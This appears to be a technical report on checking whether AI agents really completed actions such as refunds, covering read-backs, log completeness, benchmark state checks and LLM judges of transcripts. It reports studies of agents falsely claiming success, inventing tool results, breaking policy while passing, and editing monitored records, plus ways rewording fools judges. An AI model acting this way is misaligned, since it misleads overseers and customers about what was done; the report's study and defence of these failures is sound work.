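A system by He and Yu is designed to distinguish an empty result from missing data. Each component numbers its records, groups them into signed batches and links each batch to the one before. A separate system stores the latest number. If records 41 and 42 are missing between 40 and 43, a search returns the status "gap". If the records stop at 40 but the separate system has stored 45, the status is "truncated". The other statuses are "tampered" and "complete". He and Yu prove that if an empty search has the status "complete", the trusted instrumentation observed and accepted no matching event in that period.

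The researchers tested this with 60 questions about whether a healthy service had suffered a fault while a neighboring one was failing. Agents using ordinary logs and other standard monitoring data wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time. In all 60 cases, the new system correctly certified that no fault had occurred, though a perfect score on 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. When the researchers interrupted the network in another 30 trials, the system reported a gap 28 times and a truncated record twice.

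Proof that a log is intact covers only events that the instrumentation could observe. If half of a company's refunds go through an old program that produces no records, the log can have no gaps in its numbering and a status of "complete" while containing only 50% of the refunds. An auditor therefore also needs a list of the ways a refund can happen.

A search of Figuera's public log can return ten genuine receipts when twenty exist. The log's operator may withhold some, the search index may omit them, or the owner may search the wrong log. Owners can guard against this by downloading the whole log, by having services submit receipts to several independent logs, or by using a log that provides a signed statement that its search results are complete. None of these measures would reveal actions an agent took without calling a participating service. Figuera suggests requiring regular "heartbeat"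 receipts from a few chosen services, so that a missing receipt would be a warning. Heartbeats would show that the agent and those services were still producing receipts, but the agent could keep sending them while issuing refunds through a service that produces no receipts.

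## How to check the state of the world after an action

A read-back is a separate read, made after an action, that checks whether a postcondition holds. A postcondition is a statement, written before the action, of what must be true afterwards. For example, if an agent is supposed to send a customer $40, the read-back checks the account to see whether the money moved. This check is needed because a receipt can be genuine and a log complete even when the customer hasn't received the money.

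### The procedure, worked through for one refund

For the broken kettle, a read-back has seven steps.

1. Write the postcondition. By noon on Friday, the payment processor's ledger must show exactly one settled refund on order 1182, for $40, to the card that paid for the order.
2. Record the state before the action. At 10:02 on Monday, the ledger shows no refunds on the order.
3. Act. The agent sends `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)` and gets back "submitted" and the identifier `rf_90317`.
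4. Wait until a successful refund would have reached the ledger.
5. Read the ledger by a path that does not share the refund tool's cache or code. Here, a small separate program queries the ledger with its own read-only password.
6. Compare the reading with the postcondition.
7. Check that nothing else changed. The program lists every refund made with the agent's credentials since 10:02 and finds only `rf_90317`.

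The postcondition should come from the task, not from the agent's request. If the agent mistypes a $40 refund as $4 and the program copies its expected value from the request, the program will find a $4 refund and report success. It should instead take the expected value from the shop's record of what the customer paid.

The postcondition should also be false before the action. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, built this test into its telecom tasks. Each task has functions that create a problem, such as switching a phone to airplane mode, functions that solve it, and assertions about the final state. The researchers checked that the assertions held after the whole solution had run and that the task did not count as solved before then. An operator can do the same by running the comparison on the Monday morning record. If the comparison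 passes, either a colleague has already refunded the kettle or the check is broken.

Step 7 is harder in a live shop than in a test. Other people and programs change the ledger all day, so a comparison of the whole ledger would always find differences. Limiting the comparison to changes made with the agent's credentials removes most of these differences, but it also hides indirect effects. If the agent cancels an order and another program automatically refunds it, the refund appears under that program's name.

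### Confirmed, contradicted or not checked

A read-back should return "confirmed" if a valid reading matched the postcondition, "contradicted" if a valid reading conflicted with it, and "not checked" in all other cases.

| What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|
| One settled refund of $40 and no other changes | Confirmed |
| One settled refund of $4 | Contradicted |
| Two settled refunds of $40 | Contradicted |
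| The right refund, plus one the agent made on order 1128 by mistake | Contradicted |
| No refund by noon on Friday | Contradicted |
| No refund on Monday afternoon | Not checked |
| The ledger query timed out | Not checked |
| The reading came from a copy of the ledger made before the request | Not checked |

A monitor with only two values has to count the last three rows as successes or failures. Suppose that, of 1,000 refunds, a program confirms 700, contradicts 10 and can't check 290. A dashboard that counts everything except the contradictions as success will show a 99.0% success rate, but for the 290 unchecked refunds it is only repeating what was requested. Among the refunds the program checked, the rate is 98.6%. If the readings are right, the true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 70% to 99%, depending on how many of the other 290 went through.

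A "confirmed" result can still be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 refunds, the read-back wrongly showed 5 of the 50 failed refunds as done. A result should therefore include the time of the reading and the name of the system that supplied it.

### Stale copies and shared code

Databases often keep extra copies, called replicas, which receive each change slightly after the main copy does. A program that reads a replica too soon after a refund will not find the refund, even though the main copy has recorded it. If the agent then issues the refund again, the shop may pay twice.

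A cache, a temporary store of recent values, can cause the opposite mistake, a false confirmation. Suppose the refund tool puts the new total in a cache and then sends it to the ledger, which rejects it. Any program that reads the total through that cache will get a value that reflects a refund that never happened. A false confirmation is usually worse than a false contradiction, because it gives nobody a reason to check again.

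Reading the main copy avoids both problems. If that would slow the ledger down, the program can read a replica and check that it has caught up, for example by confirming that its version number is at least as high as the ledger's was when the agent acted.

Shared code can hide a mistake even when the data are fresh. Suppose a customer is owed $40, but the refund tool sends the number 40 to a payment service that counts in cents, so the customer gets 40 cents. If the same developer wrote the code that reads refunds back, that code may fetch the 40 and label it as dollars. The two errors cancel out, and the reading matches the postcondition even though the bank statement would show $0.40.

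The failures the operator worries about determine how independent the path needs to be. A separate program that reads the same ledger will catch a faulty refund tool but not a faulty ledger. To catch a double posting like the one in *FinalityBench*, the program would have to compare the ledger with the processor's record.

### How long to wait

A missing refund means little if the program looks too early. Let p be the chance that a refund fails, and F(t) the share of successful refunds that have reached the ledger by time t. If failed refunds never appear there, then

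P(failed | missing at time t) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − F(t))]

With a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives these probabilities.

| Successful refunds already in the ledger | Chance that a missing refund has failed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent learns nothing from an empty ledger if it checks before any refund could have arrived. Even by the time 90% of successful refunds would have appeared, a missing one is still more likely to be slow than to have failed. But a matching entry can confirm the refund as soon as it appears. The program can therefore check the ledger at intervals, stop if it finds the refund, and report a contradiction only at the deadline or when the service records a definite failure.

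A service can make waiting easier by reporting whether work is slow or stuck. kpt's *CRD Status Convention*, written for software that manages computer clusters, defines two conditions for this. "Reconciling" means the system does not yet match what the user asked for, and "Stalled" means the responsible program is not making the expected progress. If a payment service reported similar conditions, a monitor could keep waiting while a payment was in progress and call a person if it stalled.

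Sometimes the deadline for a postcondition comes after the agent has finished its work. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives the example of an airline task in which the agent canceled two reservations and told the customer that the refunds would take 5 to 7 business days. A program could then confirm the cancellations and the pending refunds. Confirming that the money had arrived required a second postcondition with a later deadline, and a program outside the finished agent session had to check it.

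### Reads made by the agent

An agent should itself read the state back after an action, because it may be able to correct a mistake before continuing. Its reads are less useful for monitoring, because the agent decides whether to look, what to look at and how to interpret the result, and a mistaken belief can affect all three.

In the airline task, the agent canceled the reservations and immediately announced success without fetching them again to check. AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built to check transcripts against an agent's instructions, had predicted that the agent would fetch them again. τ²-bench gave the run a perfect score because the database happened to be correct. Sharma and colleagues point out that in a real deployment a tool call can fail silently or return stale results, and the same behavior would then produce a false success.

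An agent may also lack the access it needs, as in the Gemini CLI file loss, where the agent could not search outside the project folder. An agent with too much access can edit the record that the monitor reads, such as a ticket's status, and make the check pass without doing the work.

The harness or a separate service should run a fixed query against a record that the agent can't change. The result can still go to the agent, so that it can act on a measurement instead of another acknowledgement.

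### Effects that nobody can read directly

Some postconditions concern facts that no database holds. Suppose the agent emails the customer about the refund, and the shop wants to know whether the customer has read the message. A copy in the "sent" folder shows that the mail program sent it. The receiving mail server's reply shows that the server accepted the message, though it may have filed it as spam. Some companies put a small image in their emails and record when a device loads it, but a mail program can load the image without anyone looking at it, or block it even though the customer reads the message.

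A reply from the customer that mentions the $40 is much better evidence, because the customer would be unlikely to mention it without having read the email. Silence shows little, since most people don't answer such messages. The shop could ask the customer to click a button to accept the refund, but the extra work for the customer may not be worth it.

The usual solution is to narrow the postcondition to something a program can check, such as "the customer's mail server accepted the message", and to report the rest as not checked. The dashboard must use the narrower wording too, because a label such as "customer informed" would imply more than the program checked.

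### The end-to-end argument

Engineers working on computer networks worked out the reasoning behind read-backs. Saltzer and colleagues explain it with a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. A's disk may return bad data. Software on either machine may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may have a brief fault, the network may lose or alter data, and either computer may crash partway through.

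A program that copies a file from computer A to computer B can confirm the transfer with an "end-to-end check and retry". Computer A keeps a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, computer B reads its new copy back from the disk, calculates the checksum again and sends it to A. If the two match, the transfer is complete, and if not, the program starts again. The alternative is to protect every step with its own checks and retries, but this takes a lot of work and still depends on all the software being correct. A more reliable network reduces the number of retries, but the program still needs the final check.

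The paper describes what happened at M.I.T. when programmers relied on checks of each step instead. The network checked data as it moved between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, but not while a gateway stored it. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The checks between gateways worked as designed, but they did not detect these swaps. Over time the fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

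An agent's refund passes through a similar series of hops, and traces, signed receipts and acknowledgements each cover only one hop. According to Saltzer and colleagues, the acknowledgement an application really needs is "I did it", which only the application that carries out the action can provide.

The argument depends on identifying the ends correctly. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live phone call with a recorded voice message. In a call, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so the network should not delay the sound to repair small errors. Someone playing a recording can't ask, so accuracy matters more than speed. For the kettle, the end might be the processor's ledger if the shop wants to balance its books, or the customer's bank account if it wants to confirm that the customer has the money.

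Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and accept that checks along the way can save work. If a network loses 1 message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, so repeating the entire transfer after each failure would be slow. Long agent tasks have the same problem. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time finishes without an error in about 61% of runs.

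Sending a file again is harmless, but an agent that repeats a refund or a deletion may do harm. The agent should therefore read the state back at the end and also before any step that depends on an earlier one and is hard to undo.

### Desired and observed state in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on groups of computers, records requests and measurements separately. *Resources + Controllers Overview* explains that an object's `spec` holds the state the user wants and its `status` holds the state the system has observed. A user might set `replicas: 3` in the spec to ask for three copies of a web server. If one crashes, the spec still contains 3, but the status can show that only two are running.

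Programs called controllers compare the desired state with the actual state and try to make them match. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring the measured temperature to the set one. A controller keeps reading the state after its first action, so it can respond to later failures, whereas a single read-back describes only one moment. The documentation notes that a cluster may never reach a stable state.

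Kubernetes' *KEP-2527* (2021) records that developers for years tested status fields by asking whether the system could rebuild the whole status by observation if somebody erased it. They wanted to keep "what I asked for" separate from "what it actually is". An auditor can apply the same test to an agent's dashboard. A count of settled refunds passes if a program can rebuild it from the bank's records, and fails if the only source is the agent's list of requests.

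However, the proposal dropped the rule because several interfaces already broke it and its author thought that enforcing it made others needlessly complicated. Controllers may now write acknowledged requests into the status, although the guidance still prefers observations. In one of the proposal's examples, a user requests an amount of processor time, and the program managing the machine copies that number into the status if it can grant the request. The number shows that the program accepted the request, not how much processor time the software is using. A field called "status" can therefore hold an acknowledgement, even in a system designed to separate requests from observations.

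A status can also be accurate but out of date. Kubernetes numbers each version of the spec, and a field called `observedGeneration` records which version the status describes. KodeKloud, a training site, warns that if this number is lower than the latest version's, a "ready" status refers to an earlier request. Without this field, a monitor that reads the status just after a change could mistake the old request's success for the new one's.

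### When a read is worth its cost

Reading the state costs money and time. A read is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action failed, d is the share of failures that the read detects, L is the loss avoided by detecting one, and c is the cost of the read. For the kettle, with a 5% failure rate, a 90% detection rate and a $40 loss, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × $40 = $1.80. An automated query almost certainly costs less than that. Five minutes of work by an employee paid $24 an hour costs $2, so checking each refund by hand would lose money.

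The failure rate should account for what the operator already knows. If the payment service returns an error for 30 of every 50 failures, as in the earlier example, only 2.1% of the refunds with a "success" reply have failed. Reading one of these refunds is worth about $0.74 if the read still catches 90% of the remaining failures.

False alarms reduce the value of a read-back. The read-back in that example raised 9 false alarms per 1,000 refunds. If the agent responded to each one with a second $40 refund, the shop would lose an average of $0.36 per request, and the value of the read-back would fall from $1.80 to $1.44. Having a person check each alarm before the agent pays again would probably cost less.

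L is the loss that detection can still prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If the agent sends $4,000 to a stranger and the bank can't recover it, a read-back will reveal the mistake but won't return the money. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more checking when the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse or an agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. It lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. For these, the operator should do more checks beforehand, such as asking a person to approve the account number.

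The same report warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Reading in batches helps reduce that cost. One nightly query can compare every refund in the ledger with the day's postconditions, but it finds each failure some hours later. Saltzer and colleagues give bank audits as an example of such a high-level check, which can find both a withdrawal from the wrong account and a fault in the underlying database.

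An operator who has never read the state also doesn't know p. Reading a random sample of refunds gives an estimate of p, but every refund outside the sample remains "not checked".

### How benchmarks grade the final state

State checks are easier in agent tests than in a live business because researchers can control the entire test environment. Their benchmarks differ mainly in how they define the correct state.

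τ²-bench can combine several kinds of check, including a check of the database, assertions about particular facts, and a comparison of the actions taken with those in the solution. In its telecom tasks, only assertions about the final state count. If a customer has no phone service, for example, an assertion checks whether the simulated phone is connected. The simulated customer also has 15 tools for reading the phone's state, so an agent that wrongly announces success may hear that the phone still doesn't work, which probably makes false successes rarer.

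AppWorld gives agents simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon. According to *ProST* (2025), the benchmark has 750 tasks and tests the final database against several handwritten assertions, which allow different ways of doing a task but also check for unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades 224 tasks in workplace software by comparing the state before and after the run.

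Microsoft's ThinkingBox compares the complete final database with one correct version. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent reports that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. To catch this, the evaluator collects the records through a tool that the agent never sees. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the same data, so any difference at the end must come from that run.

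*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used ThinkingBox to test 18 models on 507 business tasks, with each model attempting each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, passing 66.5% of its runs. It passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks (47.5%) and none on 106. Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of its runs and succeeded at least once on 476 tasks, but passed all 20 runs on only 68 (13.4%). The paper gives a higher figure, 17.6%, for Kimi-K3's reliability over 20 runs because it estimates this from the pass rate on each task. Because results vary this much between runs, an agent's past success on a task is a poor reason to skip the read-back on a later run.

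The researchers also asked how many failures a simpler monitor would have missed. They took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and applied three tests that do not use the database.

| Test | Failed runs that passed it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message that asked no question | 84.9% |
| It had also called at least one tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

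These rates may include runs in which the final message admitted that the agent did not finish, so they are not rates of false success. They do show that a tidy ending is weak evidence of success. The database comparison found wrong values in 77.6% of the failed runs, missing changes in 25.4% and unwanted extra changes in 43.3%. A check for only the requested change could have missed the extra ones, which is the reason for the last step of a read-back.

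Comparing the whole database works only when a task has one correct final state, so Li and colleagues had to exclude tasks with several reasonable outcomes. Handwritten assertions can accept more than one outcome, but they catch only the side effects that their author thought to test for.

A correct final state does not guarantee a correct report either. On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the grade does not depend on the agent's final message. An agent that refunded the kettle but told the customer that the shop had refused could still pass.

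Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored the two separately. They placed 20 models in simulated houses, where each model controlled a robot, saw only its camera images and received no signal that an action had worked. A typical task was to find an object and switch it on. Each run had to end with a report, which a program compared with the hidden state of the house. The score W is 1 if the final state is correct. The score B is 1 only if the final state is correct and the robot has also reported it correctly, so

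W − B = the share of runs with a correct state but no correct report

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks (W of 40.4% and 39.9%), but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often reached the goal and then carried on until it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to false reports. When Chen and colleagues told the robots whether their actions had worked, the models generally completed more tasks, but some still reported badly. Better feedback may therefore not be enough to make an agent's reports reliable.

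### Correct results reached by the wrong procedure

An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-5 then judged from each transcript whether the agent obeyed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. A run passed the stricter test only if it passed the benchmark and all six checks.

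| Model and domain | Passed the benchmark | Also had no violations | Passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had looked better than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but the stricter test reversed their order. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the policy did not allow, while Mistral-Large-3 often gave customers false information, including wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. A customer could therefore expect the wrong refund even when the database held the right amount.

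Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. They could not tell from this review how many violations the judge had missed. All three models are now well behind the best available, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

The share of corrupt successes also depends on what counts as a violation, because one minor misstatement disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. In the airline run that Sharma and colleagues examined, AgentPex marked the agent down for the missing read-back and for something as small as remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense".

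Some of the successes resulted from a flaw in the benchmark. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated user sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. If the correct final state matches the starting state, such a run can pass a state check even though the agent did nothing.

A read-back can check some rules of procedure. If the shop's identity system records when a customer passed the identity check, the postcondition for the kettle can require the check to come before the refund. The program can then test the rule using records that the agent did not write. There is no such record for rules about what the agent may tell a customer, so somebody has to check those in the transcript.

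## How well monitors judge success from transcripts

Many operators use a second language model, called a judge, to read an agent's transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task. This is easy to set up because the judge needs no access to a bank or database, but it also means the judge has only the transcript as evidence of whether a refund went through. Some transcripts contain good evidence of failure, such as an error the agent ignored or a call it never made, but the judge has to detect it.

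### False success in two benchmarks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested judges on runs that two benchmarks had already graded by checking the final state. The first set contained 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. "Successfully" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. A failed run was labeled a false success if its message contained only claims, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous otherwise. In a human check of 200 labels, 91.5% were judged correct.

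| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

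The low rate of false success in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the phone, suggests that independent checking prevents false success but doesn't prove it. Telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains. The phrase lists may also suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, since a message such as "your data is working again" matches neither list. This probably doesn't fully explain the low rate, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a missed false success, the share would be only 21%. A proper test would run the same telecom tasks with customers who can check the phone and customers who can't.

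The second set came from AppWorld, where agents record a status of "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing a closing message. These agents used much older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. Two of the four agent designs recorded a status in 2,602 runs, and it was "success" every time. Advani excluded both designs because a status that never varies can't show whether a task succeeded.

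The other two designs sometimes recorded "fail". They recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) the status was "success". They recorded "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their "success" statuses were false, which is the rate an operator would care about more.

### What the judges responded to

Advani gave five judges 295 of the τ²-bench runs and used AUROC to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

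| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Full transcript and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | Not tested |

Other prompts asked the judge to use a checklist, go through the transcript turn by turn, or read only the user's requests and the tool data. None scored above 0.64. The task specification listed the actions that the agent should have taken, so a careful judge could have compared them with the calls in the transcript. When the transcripts included the closing message, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632, which is still poor. Advani compares the 0.632 with 0.640 and argues that the specification didn't help, but the 0.640 came from transcripts without the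 closing message.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated failed runs as much more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. That is partly reasonable, since an admission is evidence of failure. The stronger evidence is that four of the five judges did better, one of them only slightly, when they couldn't see the agent's closing message.

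Experiments that change a transcript's wording but not the outcome give stronger evidence. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, and each of two judges changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's reasoning in 800 runs of web tasks but left its actions and observations unchanged. This raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress misled the judges more than changing the style did, and neither better prompts nor more computing time for the judge fully solved the problem.

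Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran the opposite test, changing what the agent did while keeping the judge's input the same. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, which looks like partial detection. But it flagged the original, correct runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical. Mohammadi therefore scores a judge by

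Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these faults, Δ was zero. When the same model read the full transcript and had to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs. So even a small model (14 billion parameters) can find a fault that is visible in the transcript if told to look. The model was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge caught one promise every time but the other three only once in 42 runs.

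### Simple classifiers

Advani recommends replacing judges with simple classifiers for the first stage of monitoring. These classifiers count the words and word pairs in a transcript, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labeled examples which combinations are associated with false success. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds. On tasks excluded from its training data, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When each method flagged a tenth of the τ²-bench runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

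The classifier's 72% and the judge's 13% come from different mixes of runs. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged only a tenth of its runs could have caught no more than 22% of them. A rough recalculation for the classifier's mix puts the judge at about 16%, still far below the classifier's 72%.

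The 72% is probably too high for new tasks. Advani's figures at three flag rates imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the classifier's 0.94 when training and test runs shared tasks than to its 0.83 on new tasks.

The AppWorld result is weaker than it looks, because the test included only failed runs and compared those the agent reported as successes with those it reported as failures. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would score 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 shows little about their ability. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it could predict which status an agent would record after failing, but an operator can already read that status and wants to know whether the task succeeded.

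Classifiers also depend on surface features of the text. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. One trained on 2024 models and tested on newer ones scored 0.73. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a linear classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83 but made a more complex classifier worse. Someone has to check the state of the world to produce those labels.

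The classifier changed its verdict on 10 of 50 reworded messages (20%), about the same rate as the judges. The rewording had turned honest reports of failure into false claims of success. For instance, "I'm unable to process this refund" had become a claim that the refund had gone through. By the study's own definition, the classifier was right to flag those 10 messages and missed the other 40, although Advani counts the 10 changes as a weakness.

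*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows how easily irrelevant features can produce a good score. On its τ-bench runs, transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 for airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.46 for retail tasks. With the same agent and settings, a text-based detector scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open-weight model did, so its score depended partly on which model wrote the customer's messages.

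The agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, gave a better result of 0.787. They can show that something unusual is happening to the agent, but they contain no new information about the customer's account. In a set of failures without tool errors, the score fell to 0.624.

A classifier may still help an operator who can't check every refund in the ledger. When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of those were false successes, so checking the records for flagged runs would find far more failures than checking a random sample of the same size. The operator would also need to check a random sample to estimate how many failures the classifier misses.

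### Newer judges

Four of Advani's five judges date from 2024 or early 2025. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 516 runs involving web searches, files, databases and office software. Given only the transcript, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67 and GPT-5.1 scored 54 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

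Judges scored much higher when they had access to the environment. With tools for searching the web or inspecting the final state, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. DeepSeek with tools beat every judge that read only the transcript, including models that are stronger overall.

Judges do much better on phone tasks, where the transcript includes screenshots. In Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human labels on 90.9% of 931 runs. With only the final screenshot, judges were 81% to 86% accurate, depending on the model. A screenshot taken after an action can measure what happened, because the screen would look different if, for example, the agent had failed to turn on airplane mode.

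Agreement with people is an imperfect standard. The labelers in this study watched recordings of the same runs, so if an app displayed a note but failed to save it, both the people and the judge could be wrong. People also disagree with each other. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.58 between its verifier and human labels on task outcomes, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between humans.

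*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives an example of people and judges missing the same kind of error. Three annotators labeled 100 runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They agreed closely with each other, but a program that checked the recorded calls and values disagreed with their majority label in 18 cases. Gurram recomputed what the tools should have returned, and the results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but had described a plausible result.

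This probably explains why judges are more reliable when the transcript contains the answer. Cao and colleagues used a language model to find broken rules in τ-bench transcripts, then checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them. In the overclaiming study by Smyth and colleagues, the judge never saw the transcript and only had to compare the agent's report with a measured list of files.

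### Making the verifier retrieve its evidence

Two systems from October 2026 require a model to find evidence before it reaches a verdict. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron, which can search both the transcript and the final state of the environment. Sauron checks each requirement of a task as follows.

1. An investigator model searches for evidence and proposes a factual claim, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", with the exact location of the source.
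2. A separate checker retrieves that source. It compares exact values by program, and asks a second model about claims that need interpretation. The second model sees only the claim and the source.
3. The investigator proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if the checked claims support it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each made up of a run with an inserted fault and a clean version. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 and the verifiers all used GPT-5.6 Sol, both much more recent than Advani's models.

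| Verifier | What it could inspect | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Transcript and final state | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | Transcript | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Transcript and final state | 74% | 7% |

The gap was especially large for "silent write failures", in which the agent's action changed nothing. On Mohammadi's Δ scale, Sauron scored 1.00, Gandalf −0.10 and Autorubric −0.20. The negative scores mean that Gandalf and Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Gandalf missed these failures even though it could read the final state, so access to the evidence isn't enough.

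It is less clear which part of Sauron gives it the advantage over Gandalf. Removing the separate checker lowered Sauron's F1 by only 0.03, while removing the transcript lowered it by 0.15. Sanayei and colleagues did not report results for a version without the final state. Sauron's investigator is also instructed to treat the final state as the truth, to compare it with the transcript, and never to accept the agent's word alone. Those instructions might account for much of the advantage, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

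In a related test on long personal-assistant tasks, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's final response. Sauron cost about $3 per run, roughly four times as much as that judge. The test covered only one agent in one domain, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that text planted by an agent could still mislead the models that check the evidence.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones. It labels each piece of evidence as "attested", such as a file read or a database query, or "asserted", such as the agent's message that it has finished. This is close to the distinction between signals that measure what happened and signals that repeat what was requested. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement was met. When it can inspect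 the machine, it confirms a requirement only from a lasting result, such as a saved file, because text edited on screen may not have been saved.

VeriCUA can also return no verdict. On three benchmarks it did so in 18% to 30% of runs, and its verdicts on the rest were correct 89% to 95% of the time. It wrongly passed 5% to 14% of failed runs, compared with 15% to 28% for an ordinary judge using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Part of this improvement comes from counting every run without a verdict as a failure, which also rejects some successful runs. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion.

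### Results invented without a tool call

A monitor can't check an answer against tool results if the agent ran no tools. Gurram tested 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The share of runs in which the agent reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

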